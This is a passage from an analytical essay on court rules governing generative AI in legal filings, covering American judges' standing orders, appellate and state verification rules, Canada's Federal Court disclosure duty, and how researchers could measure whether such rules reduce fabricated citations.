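A district-wide rule and a judge's own order can also apply to the same case. The Northern District of Texas requires briefs written with generative AI to disclose that on the first page, and Starr requires his certificate as well. Comparing Starr's cases with a colleague's therefore measures the effect of adding a certificate to disclosure, not the effect of a certificate alone.

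A district-wide rule is more useful to researchers than a judge's own order in one respect, because a plaintiff can look it up before writing the complaint. But it applies to every judge in the district, so researchers need a different comparison group. A rule change in the Eastern District of Texas partly solves this problem. On December 1, 2025, the district extended to lawyers a duty to verify AI output that had previously applied only to self-represented litigants. Researchers could compare how the two groups' filings changed over the same months. That comparison assumes the filings would otherwise have changed in parallel, which is doubtful when self-represented litigants have taken up free chatbots and lawyers have bought research tools.

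### Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition

Judge Nina Wang in Colorado requires every filing to state whether its drafters used generative AI, and everyone who helped draft it must sign. If AI drafted any of it, they must also certify that a person reviewed the language and that the citations are real. In April 2026 the plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* tried to have the order struck down. The plaintiff argued that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied due process and equal protection, encroached on work product (the protected material a side prepares for its case) and amounted to legislating from the bench. Wang called the arguments "without merit" and kept the order.

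The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) defends disclosure rules more fully, arguing that courts routinely make filers state things such as the word count of a brief or who paid for an outsider's submission, and that such rules generally escape First Amendment scrutiny. The argument is convincing on speech but does not address work-product protection, which is the basis for a more serious objection to the Californian orders on keeping prompts, since prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy. Those orders only require lawyers to keep the records in case they become relevant, so the dispute will probably come when a judge asks to see them.

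The ruling has limited weight as precedent because it comes from a single trial judge, ruling on that judge's own order, and binds no one else. Still, it makes disclosure orders slightly more likely to last long enough for someone to study them.

### Why the trackers disagree

Published totals of AI-use rules range from a couple of dozen to more than nine hundred. The totals differ partly because the number of rules has grown over time, but also because the trackers count different things.

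Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* lists only orders by federal judges. In February 2024 it had 23, and Law360 calculated that about 2% of more than 1,600 district and magistrate judges had issued them. A tracker by Responsible AI in Legal Services (RAILS), a group at Duke University, also covers guidelines and other countries' rules, according to eDiscovery Today's *Analysis of AI Use in Courts* (2024). By October 2024, the RAILS tracker had more than 80 entries.

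Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* has the largest total, with 943 entries on AI in filings in late November 2026. Across all its entries, 224 required disclosure or verification and 6 prohibited AI. In June the figures were 688, 145 and 5. The tracker includes court decisions as well as rules, so a judge who punishes someone for a fabricated citation can add an entry without adopting any rule. The total is therefore weak evidence that rules and fabricated citations rise together, because some of the entries are about fabricated citations.

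Trackers can also be wrong about what a rule requires. Yeary listed Coleman's ban in April 2026, as did a National Law Review article in June, but by September Sidley was quoting its replacement. Brown, Walters and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Standing Orders* that the Eastern District of Texas prohibited self-represented litigants from using generative AI, but Sidley says it only required them to verify the output. In Harvard law student Elizabeth Guo's *AI Court Rules Tracker*, an AI agent searches for new orders every week and classifies them by strictness. Guo spot-checks the results and marks entries that nobody has yet compared with the original order.

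Such mistakes would weaken a study's findings. If a fifth of the judges listed under "ban" had no ban, and the comparison judges were all listed correctly, the measured effect would be a fifth too small. Researchers need the dated text of each order, including versions since replaced. They also need the share of cases that the orders cover. A count of rules doesn't give that share, because one rule may cover a single judge's cases or a whole district's.

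### What random assignment adds

In many districts, the clerk's office assigns each new civil case to a judge at random, often with adjustments for workload. Over enough cases, the judges in the pool receive about the same proportions of careful lawyers, careless lawyers and people using chatbots. Comparing these judges' cases therefore comes close to a natural experiment in the strict sense, in which chance sorts people into groups, and is the strongest comparison of AI-use rules in American courts.

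A study would start with a district that assigns cases randomly and has a mix of orders. The researcher would group cases by the first judge assigned, even if they were later reassigned, because reassignments are not random. The researcher would then sample filings made after the first assignment and look up every citation the same way for all judges. Counting decisions would also be misleading here, since Newman's order, for example, makes each side report the other's AI use.

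Random assignment makes the cases alike, but the judges still differ. A judge who issues an AI order may also be stricter in general, and lawyers may take more care before a strict judge with or without the order. To address this, a study can combine random assignment with difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Gonzalez's cases after June 25, 2026 with the change in the cases of colleagues who draw from the same pool. The judge's general strictness then cancels out as long as it stays constant. The study would need more than one judge who issued an order, because anything else that happened in Gonzalez's courtroom that summer would look like an effect of the order.

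No published study appears to have used this design for AI orders. The nearest is Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, which compares federal cases filed before and after ChatGPT's release, not cases assigned to different judges. It covers about 2.8 million filings and finds that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% to 16.94%. The rise remains after controls for district and type of case, but Cohen-Sasson presents the study as descriptive, not causal. Its method of linking the text of complaints to official case records would be a good starting point for a comparison of judges.

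### Where the design is weak

Some courthouses assign cases to only one judge. For years nearly every civil case filed in Amarillo, Texas, went to Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, who wrote in his AI order that legal briefing is not among the good uses of these tools. A plaintiff who files there has in effect chosen the judge and the order, so a researcher has to exclude such cases. A district may also have several courthouses with separate pools of judges, as the Central District of California does in Los Angeles, Santa Ana and Riverside. A fair comparison has to stay within one pool.

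Related cases are another exception, because courts commonly send a new lawsuit to the judge who already has a similar one. A person who sues repeatedly over one grievance may therefore keep getting the same judge. The researcher can keep only the first case in each series.

Many cases also have two judges. In Dayton the clerk assigns each civil case to a district judge and a magistrate judge, and refers cases with self-represented litigants to the magistrate judge for most purposes. If the two judges have different orders, a study that recorded only the district judge would assign some filers to the wrong rule.

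When lawyers follow the strictest order in every case, comparing judges in the same courthouse won't show how their orders differ in effect. The comparison works better for people with only one case, who have no reason to learn another judge's rule. *The New Pro Se* finds that complaints with signs of AI drafting come disproportionately from plaintiffs who do not appear earlier in its sample. First-time litigants without lawyers may therefore be the best group to study, if they read standing orders at all. Starr's certificate requirement forces them to notice his rule, but they have to find Baylson's order themselves.

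The plaintiff writes the complaint before the clerk draws a judge, so the judge's own order can affect only later filings. The existing samples of complaints therefore cannot measure such an order's effect, but complaints can help check whether cases were assigned at random. If AI wrote 18% of the complaints that went to judges with an order and 10% of those that went to their colleagues, the assignment probably wasn't random.

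Only cases that continue past the complaint have later filings. *The New Pro Se* reports that courts dismissed 61.1% of the cases with AI-flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and that the flagged cases tended to end at an earlier stage. If a ban leads some people to give up after the complaint, the remaining filings will look better even though nobody who stayed has become more careful. To avoid this error, the researcher should measure the share of all assigned cases that ever contain a fabricated citation, including those that ended early. A fall in that share could still mean that people left, not that they became more careful, so the study should also report how many left.

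### How many cases a study needs

The number of cases needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the share of cases with a fabricated citation under judges without an order and p₂ the share under judges with one. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding an effect that does not exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

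Suppose about 1,000 of the 1,492 American decisions in Charlotin's database came from federal trial courts. Those courts have received roughly half a million civil cases since *Mata*, so p₁ would be about 0.2%. If an order halves that share to 0.1%, the study needs about 23,500 cases in each group. A judge who receives 450 civil cases a year would take 52 years to supply one group. The study could instead follow 26 judges with an order and 26 without for two years, but someone would have to check the citations in 47,000 cases.

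The rate has risen since *Mata*, so a study would now need fewer cases. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports more than 220 federal cases with AI fabrications in the first quarter of 2026. Federal courts receive about 38,000 new civil cases a quarter, so the share is now nearer 0.6%. To detect a fall to 0.3%, a study would need about 7,800 cases per group, or 17 judge-years. Both rates include only the errors that somebody noticed. A proper check would find more, which would reduce the required sample further.

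Finding out whether an order changes the use of AI takes far fewer filings. AI wrote 18% of the complaints from early 2026 that Shah and Levy studied. If it writes the same share of later filings and an order reduces this to 14%, about 1,300 filings in each group are enough to detect the change. Three judges could supply them in a year.

These sample sizes are too small because they treat every case as independent. Cases before one judge share that judge's habits and often the same lawyers. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per judge and ρ measures how much one judge's cases resemble each other. With 450 cases per judge and an invented ρ of 0.001, the factor is 1.45. Each group then needs about 34,000 cases instead of 23,500, or 76 judges for a year instead of 52.

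For the same total number of filings, a study therefore gets more precision from a few filings for each of many judges than from many filings for each of a few. If ρ is 0.01 in the study of AI use, 50 judges with 35 filings each (1,750 in all) give about the same precision as 16 judges with 450 each (7,200 in all). But it would be hard to find 50 judges who have comparable orders and draw cases from the same pools as colleagues without one. A study would almost certainly have to combine many districts and compare judges only within each district.

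### Whether persisting fabrications prove disclosure rules useless

In the National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026), Ryan Walter argues that disclosure requirements "of all kinds are not working". His evidence is that courts and opponents across the United States have caught over 1,500 AI fabrications in three years, more than 650 of them in 2026. Another National Law Review article says that sanctions, warnings and more than 300 standing orders have failed to stop the trend.

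Walter's number is probably wrong. The day before the article appeared on June 5, 2026, Charlotin's database held 1,545 decisions worldwide, and it still had fewer than 1,500 American entries in October. But the American total was large and growing, so a correct figure would not have changed the argument much.

Judging the rules by the national total of fabricated citations is a bigger mistake, because most judges have no disclosure order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total would have doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 without any orders, and that orders covering a tenth of all cases cut fabrications in those cases by half. The total would then reach 1,900, a rise of 90% instead of 100%. Nobody could tell from that total alone that the orders had halved fabrications where they applied. The number of people filing without lawyers has also grown quickly. According to *The New Pro Se*,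 self-represented plaintiffs filed 54.7% more federal civil cases in an average quarter after ChatGPT's release than before it.

A fairer test would compare the share of cases under disclosure orders with the share of fabricated citations that come from those cases, but Walter gives neither. If the orders cover 20% of cases and those cases produce 20% of the fabricated citations, the orders make no visible difference. If those cases produce only 11%, the rate under an order is about half the rate elsewhere.

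Even this test would be biased if judges adopt orders because of trouble in their own courtrooms. On April 16, 2026, Magistrate Judge Bill Davis of Texas questioned a plaintiff about inaccuracies in a report to the court, and the plaintiff admitted that they came from AI. The same day, Davis issued the order in *Laud Essandoh v. Capital One Bank NA* (2026), which requires a certificate with any document prepared with AI. A count that ignored the timing would wrongly record the errors as occurring under a certification rule. The case is better evidence about the milder district-wide duty to verify AI output, which was already in force and did not prevent the errors, though a single case can't show how often that duty fails.

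Walter also argues that Rule 11 already requires lawyers to check their citations, so a lawyer who recklessly ignores it will not take more care because of a second signature. This is plausible for lawyers, and LoDuca's sworn statement in *Mata* supports it. The argument is weaker for self-represented litigants, who may not know about Rule 11 or that chatbots invent cases. A certificate that mentions both might be their first warning. An order could therefore work for them but not for lawyers, and pooling the two groups in a study would produce a result somewhere in between.

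Walter adds that courts can discover a breach of a disclosure rule only after the filing is in, but that depends on the type of rule. Magistrate Judge John Love of Texas takes a missing certificate to mean that AI wrote none of the document, so the clerk cannot spot a breach. In Nebraska and before Wang, everyone must state whether they used AI, so a clerk can see at once when the statement is missing. A false statement is equally hard to catch under both kinds of rule. But where everyone must file a statement, researchers can count the share of filings that include one, which gives them part of the compliance rate without an AI detector.

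Walter would require lawyers to file a copy of every case they cite, instead of disclosing AI use, and have court software reject any citation without a matching copy. Walter reasons that a fabricated case would always be rejected because it has no text. But when Castel ordered the lawyers in *Mata* to produce their cases, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Software that only matched names to attachments would have accepted those excerpts. To catch them, it would have to compare each copy with a reliable database of decisions, and a court with access to such a database could look up the citations itself.

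## US appeals courts and state court systems that set one rule for all their judges

A standing order covers one judge's cases, but an appeals court can adopt a rule for every appeal it hears, and a state's court leaders can adopt one for every courthouse in the state. Lawyers then have fewer rules to look up, but researchers can no longer compare neighbouring judges and have to compare whole courts with each other or over time. Two federal appeals courts are a natural starting point because they considered similar certificates and reached opposite decisions.

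### The Fifth Circuit's rejected certificate

In late 2023, the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed an addition to the certificate of compliance that filers already sign. It would have required lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that any AI-generated text had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". The court could have struck the document and punished whoever signed it for a material misrepresentation.

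The comments that the Fifth Circuit (2024) published include complaints that the proposed rule was too weak. Gary Sasso, president of the law firm Carlton Fields, called it "almost worse than no policy at all". Under the proposal, Sasso wrote, a lawyer could have ChatGPT write a brief and have a first-year associate check that the cases exist and that the brief describes them correctly. Nobody would have looked for the cases that ChatGPT missed, including those that hurt the client's argument. Every verification rule has this limit, because checking the citations in a brief does not show whether they are the right ones.

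Others objected to the word "human". Alan Goldstein, a lawyer in California, wanted the checking done by an attorney admitted to practise before the court or by someone that attorney supervised. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas and Maura Grossman, whose essay had argued that Rule 11 already covers invented cases, suggested leaving AI out of the certificate and having every filer certify that someone had reviewed the citations and legal analysis for accuracy. Their version needs no definition of AI, and a lawyer who doesn't know that a research tool contains AI can still sign it truthfully.

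Most lawyers who commented on the Fifth Circuit's proposed AI rule seemed to oppose it, according to Bloomberg Law, and some said it was unnecessary because they already had to check their filings. In 2024 the court decided against a special rule "at this time". Its notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, reminds filers to check their work and warns that "I used AI" will not excuse misconduct. The notice cites appellate rule 6(b)(1)(B), on bankruptcy appeals, apparently by mistake for rule 46(b)(1)(B), on lawyers' misconduct. People also get citations wrong without AI, so anyone who audits filings needs a sample from before ChatGPT to know how many errors are ordinary mistakes.

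### Fletcher v. Experian

Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, defended the decision. The case concerned a reply brief by Heather Hersh, a lawyer appealing against sanctions on a colleague at the same firm. The court listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements, but no invented cases. Hersh attributed one of the quotations to the opponent's brief and the rest to real decisions, so a search for the case names would have found nothing wrong.

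Hersh at first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and later named six sources. The judges checked the case summaries on the free legal databases Hersh had named and found none of the quotations. Two of the six sources were generative AI products. Hersh admitted using AI only when the court asked directly, and claimed to have used it only to organise the text. The judges did not believe this claim. They imposed a $2,500 sanction and said it would probably have been lower if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

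Elrod wrote that existing rules "are well equipped to handle these types of cases". The court can discipline lawyers for conduct unbecoming a member of the bar and has inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process. But Elrod also wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better", citing 239 American cases in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers and eleven examples from trial courts within the circuit.

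Both statements can be true, because rules that let a court punish an error may not prevent it. In 2024 the court concluded that existing rules were enough to deter misconduct, but *Fletcher* is evidence only that they are enough to punish it. Suppose, using invented costs, that checking a brief takes three hours that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 each. Skipping the check saves $900, so a $2,500 fine outweighs the saving only if the lawyer expects a more than 36% chance of being caught and fined. Lawyers also risk losing clients and their reputation, which probably deters them more than the fine does.

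The rising number of cases doesn't show that the court should have adopted the certificate, because it would have applied only to papers filed in the appeals court, and Elrod's eleven examples all come from trial courts. Hersh's history is also discouraging for supporters of certificates. In June 2025 a magistrate judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly in another case, and Hersh swore that the firm was reinforcing diligence and candour. The brief in *Fletcher* followed about three months later.

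### The Tenth Circuit's certification rule

The Tenth Circuit, which is based in Denver and hears appeals from six western states, also relied on its existing powers for a while. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), Rashonna Moore, a self-represented litigant, had cited eleven cases that the judges could not find and misused two real ones. The judges ordered Moore to produce copies of the missing cases or explain where they came from. Moore replied more than two weeks late, blamed inconsistent citation formats, and supported this explanation with another case that did not exist.

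The judges ruled against Moore on the merits and, in the alternative, dismissed the appeal as a sanction. They also ordered Moore to state in any future filing, under penalty of perjury, whether AI had been used and that every cited case was real, which in effect created a disclosure and certification rule for one person.

Moore cited another missing case even after receiving an order that listed the earlier ones, a much stronger warning than a certificate gives. This suggests that some people will sign any certificate without checking. Moore's example can't show how many, because litigants who heed a warning don't produce decisions like this one.

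Two months later the court imposed a $1,000 sanction over AI errors in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, the subject of Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*. In September 2026 it proposed a rule. The clerk of the court, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings but said the court kept seeing unchecked AI-assisted papers, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters. The Fifth Circuit also thought the duty already existed, but the two courts disagreed about whether repeating it would help.

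The court received only a few comments and adopted the rule on November 20, effective January 1, 2027. According to *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, the rule does not prohibit AI but requires lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify that a person checked the document before filing. That person must have confirmed that every cited authority exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that the cited decisions support the arguments. The filing must not serve an improper purpose, such as delay, and the record must support its factual claims.

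The last two requirements closely resemble Rule 11, which governs federal trial courts but not appeals. The objection that Rule 11 already covers invented cases is therefore weaker in an appeals court. The disciplinary rule that Elrod relied on applies only to lawyers, so the Tenth Circuit had to use its inherent power against Moore, along with a rule requiring appellants' briefs to cite supporting authority. The new rule states the duty in one place for lawyers and non-lawyers.

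Besides striking a document or dismissing an appeal, the court can treat the affected argument as waived, affirm the decision under appeal, impose fines and order payment of the other side's legal fees, as Henderson reported. РАПСИ adds that the court can penalize the lawyer, the client or both, and that lawyers may also face disciplinary proceedings.

Hardly any of this is new. The Tenth Circuit had already dismissed Moore's appeal in the alternative and said it would strike any later filing without the required statement. The Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*. The Tenth Circuit's filers mainly gain notice, because they can now learn the duty and the possible consequences from the court's rules instead of from an opinion in someone else's case.

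Some of the penalties, such as treating an argument as waived, dismissing the appeal or affirming the decision below, also hurt only the side that appealed. If the other side invents a quotation, dismissing the appeal would reward it, so the court has to strike the brief or impose a monetary penalty instead. Dismissal can also punish a client for a lawyer's failure to check. And a federal rule forbids appeals courts to enforce a local requirement of form in a way that makes a party lose rights over a failure that was not wilful. Someone who checked every citation but forgot the certificate could probably rely on that rule.

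### Whether the Tenth Circuit was first

The Tenth Circuit would be the first of the 13 federal appeals courts with a separate requirement on AI, as InternetUA reported. Henderson calls the rule unprecedented, which is correct in that narrow sense. But the Fifth Circuit had drafted a similar certificate three years earlier, and trial judges had required certificates since 2023. For example, in the Tenth Circuit's own city, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) sets out Judge Wang's requirement for every filing.

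The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, whose judges hear some of the circuit's bankruptcy appeals, had already issued a general order on AI in September 2025. In that order, *In re Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025), the judges wrote that chatbots lacked the "guarantees of accuracy and reliability" that legal writing requires. Oklahoma's criminal appeals court, a state court in the same region, has its own verification rule.

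These earlier rules affect what a study can measure. A Denver lawyer who already signs Wang's certificate has probably adopted a checking routine, so the new rule may change little in that lawyer's appeals. The effect should be larger among people who have never faced such a requirement. If researchers find a small average effect, they should analyze the two groups separately before concluding that certificates don't work.

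### What a before-and-after comparison could find

Suppose the Tenth Circuit records 10 cases with fabricated citations in the year before its rule and 5 in the year after. The drop could plausibly be due to chance. If the underlying rate had not changed, each of the 15 cases would be equally likely to fall in either year, and a split at least as uneven as 10 and 5 would come up about 30% of the time.

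With 10 cases in the first year, the count would have to fall to 2 before a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The alternative is to wait for more data. If the court recorded 30 cases in the three years before the rule and 15 in the three years after, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. But the result would not be available until 2030, and a study of that length would still fail to detect a real halving about four times in ten.

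The longer period has another problem, because the three years before the rule would reach back to 2024, when fewer people used AI to write filings, and the years after it will have better models. Recorded cases worldwide probably fell late in 2026 anyway.

The Fifth Circuit could serve as the comparison group. Suppose its cases fall from 12 to 9 while the Tenth Circuit's fall from 10 to 5 over the same two years. The Fifth Circuit hears several times as many appeals, so comparing proportional changes makes more sense than subtracting counts. Its cases fall to 75% of their earlier number, and the Tenth Circuit's fall to 50%. Dividing 50 by 75 gives 67%, which suggests that the rule prevented a third of the cases. But the usual 95% interval around that estimate runs from a reduction of more than 80% to an increase of about 165%. The comparison removes any trend the two courts share, but it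 also adds the Fifth Circuit's random variation to the estimate.

Lawyers in the Fifth Circuit have read *Fletcher*, and several trial courts there have their own AI-use rules. Comparing the two courts would therefore measure the effect of a certificate against that of a published warning and a fine, rather than against doing nothing. This is close to the choice the two courts faced.

Researchers would also need to choose the start date carefully. Lawyers could read about the proposal in September 2026 and may have begun to check more carefully then. If they did, a study that counts the last months of 2026 as "before" would underestimate the rule's effect. The *Moore* warning of December 2025 may have had a separate effect, which a study beginning in January 2027 would miss.

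The rule may even reduce the count by changing how the court handles errors. If a clerk strikes a brief for a missing certificate and the lawyer files a corrected one, no judge would have to write about the invented case in the first version, and Charlotin's database would have nothing to record. Researchers should therefore collect the court's orders striking documents as well as its opinions.

Counting certificates would help only if everyone had to sign one, as Rodriguez and Grossman suggested. Under the proposal InternetUA described, only people who had used AI to prepare a document had to certify.

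### State systems that require checking but not disclosure

State court systems have mostly preferred verification to disclosure. New York's Part 161 requires filers to verify what AI produces but doesn't require them to disclose that they used it, and the state's October 2026 guide takes the same approach. Connecticut and Florida adopted verification rules in 2026. Law360 reported that Connecticut's broad rule requires lawyers and self-represented litigants to independently verify evidence produced by generative AI as well as citations and legal authorities. They can check a citation in a legal database, but to check an AI summary of medical records they have to read the records.

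A duty to verify can be stricter than Rule 11 or its state equivalents. Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, so a careless lawyer can argue about what was reasonable. Under a flat duty to verify each citation, the only question is whether the lawyer looked it up. Such a duty would narrow the gap that Gunder thinks led judges to write their own orders.

The Illinois Supreme Court's policy is more permissive. It allows AI use and advises judges not to require disclosure, though some do.

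Illinois and New York may have lost little by not requiring disclosure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court receives 1,000 filings, that AI wrote 200 of them, and that 20 of those contain fabricated citations. If everyone who used AI discloses it, a judge looking for the 20 bad filings has to check 200 filings instead of 1,000. If only a tenth of them disclose it, the judge sees 20 disclosures. On average, two of those are in bad filings, and the other 18 bad filings are among the 980 without a disclosure. The judge would probably find even fewer than two, because people who take the trouble to disclose are likely to have checked their citations.

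If a rule requires people to verify their filings but not to sign a statement that they did, the court has no evidence of a violation until someone finds an error. The only way to learn whether people in New York obey Part 161 is to look up the citations in a sample of their filings.

Small states have too few recorded cases for a before-and-after study to detect anything but a near-total change. Connecticut has about 1% of the American population, so its proportional share of the 1,492 American decisions that Vaquill counted would be about 16 since 2023, including those from federal courts. New York and Florida are more promising, since the same calculation gives about 90 and 100. If either state recorded 40 cases in the year before its rule and 20 in the year after, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. Researchers would still need large states without a verification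 rule for comparison.

### Cherokee County and the return to normal

Cherokee County, Georgia, adopted its AI-use rule after a publicised error. Acting after such an error is common and sensible, but it makes the rule's effect very hard to see.

When publicised AI errors are rare, a year without one gives officials almost no evidence that a court's rule worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county court has a 10% chance of such an error in any year, and that it adopts a rule after one happens. The chance that the next year passes without an error is 90% if the rule does nothing and 95% if it halves the risk. Five error-free years in a row would still happen 59% of the time under a useless rule, and the county would need 29 before that probability fell below 5%.

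The same thing happens when courts act on a high count instead of a single scandal. Suppose 100 county courts each average 2 cases with fabricated citations a year, and only chance makes some years worse than others. In a typical year, about five of these courts will have 5 or more cases, averaging about 5.4. Suppose only those five respond with a rule.

| Courts that had a bad year | Bad year | Next year | Apparent fall |
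|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted a rule that does nothing | 5.4 | 2.0 | 63% |
| Adopted a rule that prevents a quarter of cases | 5.4 | 1.5 | 72% |
| Adopted no rule | 5.4 | 2.0 | 63% |

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The useless rule appears to prevent almost two-thirds of the cases. Even when the rule works, the average falls by 3.9 cases, and 3.4 of those are a return to normal. The useful comparison is with courts that had an equally bad year and left their rules alone, shown in the last row of the table. Comparing the adopters with the other 95 courts would not help, because those courts did not start from a bad year.

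Researchers often deal with this problem by averaging several earlier years so that one bad year counts for less, which works poorly here because few people used AI to write filings in 2023. An average that reaches back that far will be too low, and a rule may then appear to have made things worse. Auditing filings from the months just before the scandal would be better, since the scandal did not determine which months those were. The auditor would also have to leave out the filing that caused the scandal, because the scandal determined which court was audited.

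This mistake is less likely with the Tenth Circuit than with Cherokee County, because Wolpert described a continuing problem and the court acted almost a year after *Moore*. But if 2026 was an unusually bad year for the court, 2027 will probably look better even if the certificate has no effect.

### When local judges add to a central rule

A central rule can set a minimum or a maximum on what filers must do. A verification rule like Connecticut's sets a minimum, since every filer in the state has at least that duty. Illinois tried to set a maximum by advising against disclosure, but some judges still require it.

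Whether local additions matter depends on the purpose of the central rule. If the rule is meant to give every filer a duty to check, additions do no harm. If it is meant to spare lawyers from looking up each judge's requirements, even a few additions can defeat that purpose. Suppose 5% of a state's judges add a disclosure rule and a lawyer appears before ten judges in a year. There is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten has such a rule, and the lawyer still has to look up all ten to find out.

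Local courts may also define AI in their own way. In California, Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence* defines generative AI to include systems with "real-time access to proprietary databases". That appears to cover the AI features of commercial legal research services, whereas Newman and several other judges exempt legal databases. A central rule would not remove such differences if it left the term undefined.

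The Fifth Circuit's refusal to set a rule also left the trial courts below it to decide for themselves. Starr kept his certificate. At a panel in April 2024, he said he might one day "peel my certification back", once people generally knew that AI can be biased and make things up, Bloomberg Law reported. By February 2026, Elrod thought ignorance of the risks was no longer an excuse. If that is right, Starr's condition has been met, at least for lawyers, yet his form now requires more checking than the original did. He may have concluded that knowing about the risk is not enough to make people check.

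Local additions help researchers. Every Illinois court operates under the same permissive policy, so comparing judges who add a disclosure rule with colleagues who don't would show the added effect of requiring disclosure. As with federal judges, a study would have to follow the same judges from before they added the requirement, because those who go against their supreme court's advice are probably stricter in other ways.

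Santa Clara County's rule is also useful to study because Stanford researchers have already estimated the share of AI-written complaints there for each year since 2022. Almost no other local court has such a baseline.

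## Canada's Federal Court and its little-used disclosure duty

Canada's Federal Court has a disclosure rule much like those of many American judges, but its chief justice has said how often people follow it. The court hears challenges to federal government decisions, mostly about immigration. Lawyers and self-represented litigants from every province appear before it.

### What the notice requires

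The court published its first notice on AI on December 20, 2023. Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024) explains that a document prepared for litigation had to open with a declaration if AI had generated any of its content. An earlier draft apparently also asked filers to explain how they had used AI and to certify that they had verified the result. Law360's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure, won't use automated decision-making tools* (2024) reports that the Canadian Bar Association objected to both requirements, because the explanation could expose privileged material and the association thought lawyers' existing duties made the certificate unnecessary. The final notice urges people to verify AI output but requires only the declaration.

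The Federal Court clarified the duty on May 7, 2024, in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024). Filers must make a declaration when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author", but not when AI only suggested changes that a person then considered and made. The sample declaration states that AI "was used to generate content in this document at paragraphs 20-30". The duty covers lawyers, self-represented litigants and interveners. It does not cover expert reports or the records that tribunals send to the court, but experts should describe any AI use when they explain their methods.

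The court also promised that a declaration "in and of itself, will not attract an adverse inference", meaning that judges will not think less of a filing because it includes one. The notice mentions no penalty for leaving out the declaration.

### Three or four declarations

In the ten months after the first notice, the court received two declarations, one in English and one in French, Justice Alan Diner said in a video for the profession, according to Schmitz (2024) in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*. Chief Justice Paul Crampton later said in National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 disclosed the use of AI.

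Suppose that 3.5% of those filings contained AI-written text, the share that Shah and Levy's detector flagged among American federal complaints from 2024. About 980 filings would then have needed a declaration. If four of them included one, the compliance rate would have been 0.4%.

The borrowed 3.5% is uncertain because it rests on only seven flagged complaints out of 200. Given chance variation, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 7%, which would put compliance between 1% and 0.2%. American complaints also differ from Canadian requests to review an immigration decision, and Mach (2026), in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts*, found too little data to say how many Canadian litigants use AI. A detector also doesn't measure exactly what the notice covers. Diner said that anyone who asks generative AI for the leading cases must declare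 it, even after checking that the cases exist. A detector would miss that use if the filer wrote every sentence.

The 28,000 is also uncertain. Immigration filings alone exceeded 24,000 in 2024, and Diner used the same number for the cases he expected that year, so the total probably counts new cases, but the duty applies to each document. If the average case produced three documents, and AI text was equally common in all of them, about 2,940 declarations were due, and four would be a compliance rate of 0.14%. "Three or four" also sounds like a recollection rather than the result of a search, so the registry may have overlooked some.

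Even so, compliance was almost certainly very low. It could have reached 50% only if no more than eight of the 28,000 filings needed a declaration. That is 0.03%, less than a hundredth of the American share.

### Videos, warnings and costs

The court first tried explaining the duty. On November 1, 2024, it posted Diner's video in English and one in French by Justice Sébastien Grammond. The English video had just over 400 views when Schmitz wrote about it three days later. If the year's total was four, the court received two declarations in the ten months before the videos and two in the two months after. The increase could be chance, since if four declarations fell at random over a year, at least two would land in the last two months about 13% of the time.

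The court then added penalties when it amended its general practice guidelines on June 20, 2025, according to *Guidelines Regarding Lawyers' Use of AI* (2025), a table of Canadian rules from ACTL, a trial lawyers' association. People who fail to declare AI use may now have to pay costs or explain why the court should not hold them in contempt.

Judges had begun to act on undeclared AI use at about the same time. In *Hussein v. Canada*, the court could not find several authorities that an immigration lawyer had cited. It issued several directions before the lawyer revealed that they had used Visto.ai, a research tool for immigration practitioners. Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators* reports that the tool had invented two cases. The lawyer had to pay $100 personally. In July 2025 Justice Fothergill removed a self-represented litigant's motion record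 from the court file, according to Law360 Canada's *Federal Court judge strikes SRL's submission in employment dispute*. He called undeclared AI use "a serious matter", especially when it comes with invented authorities. The Federal Court's *Lloyd's Register Canada Ltd. v. Choi* (2025) shows that the litigant had filed the record in March, so the court could punish a breach that occurred before it wrote penalties into its guidelines.

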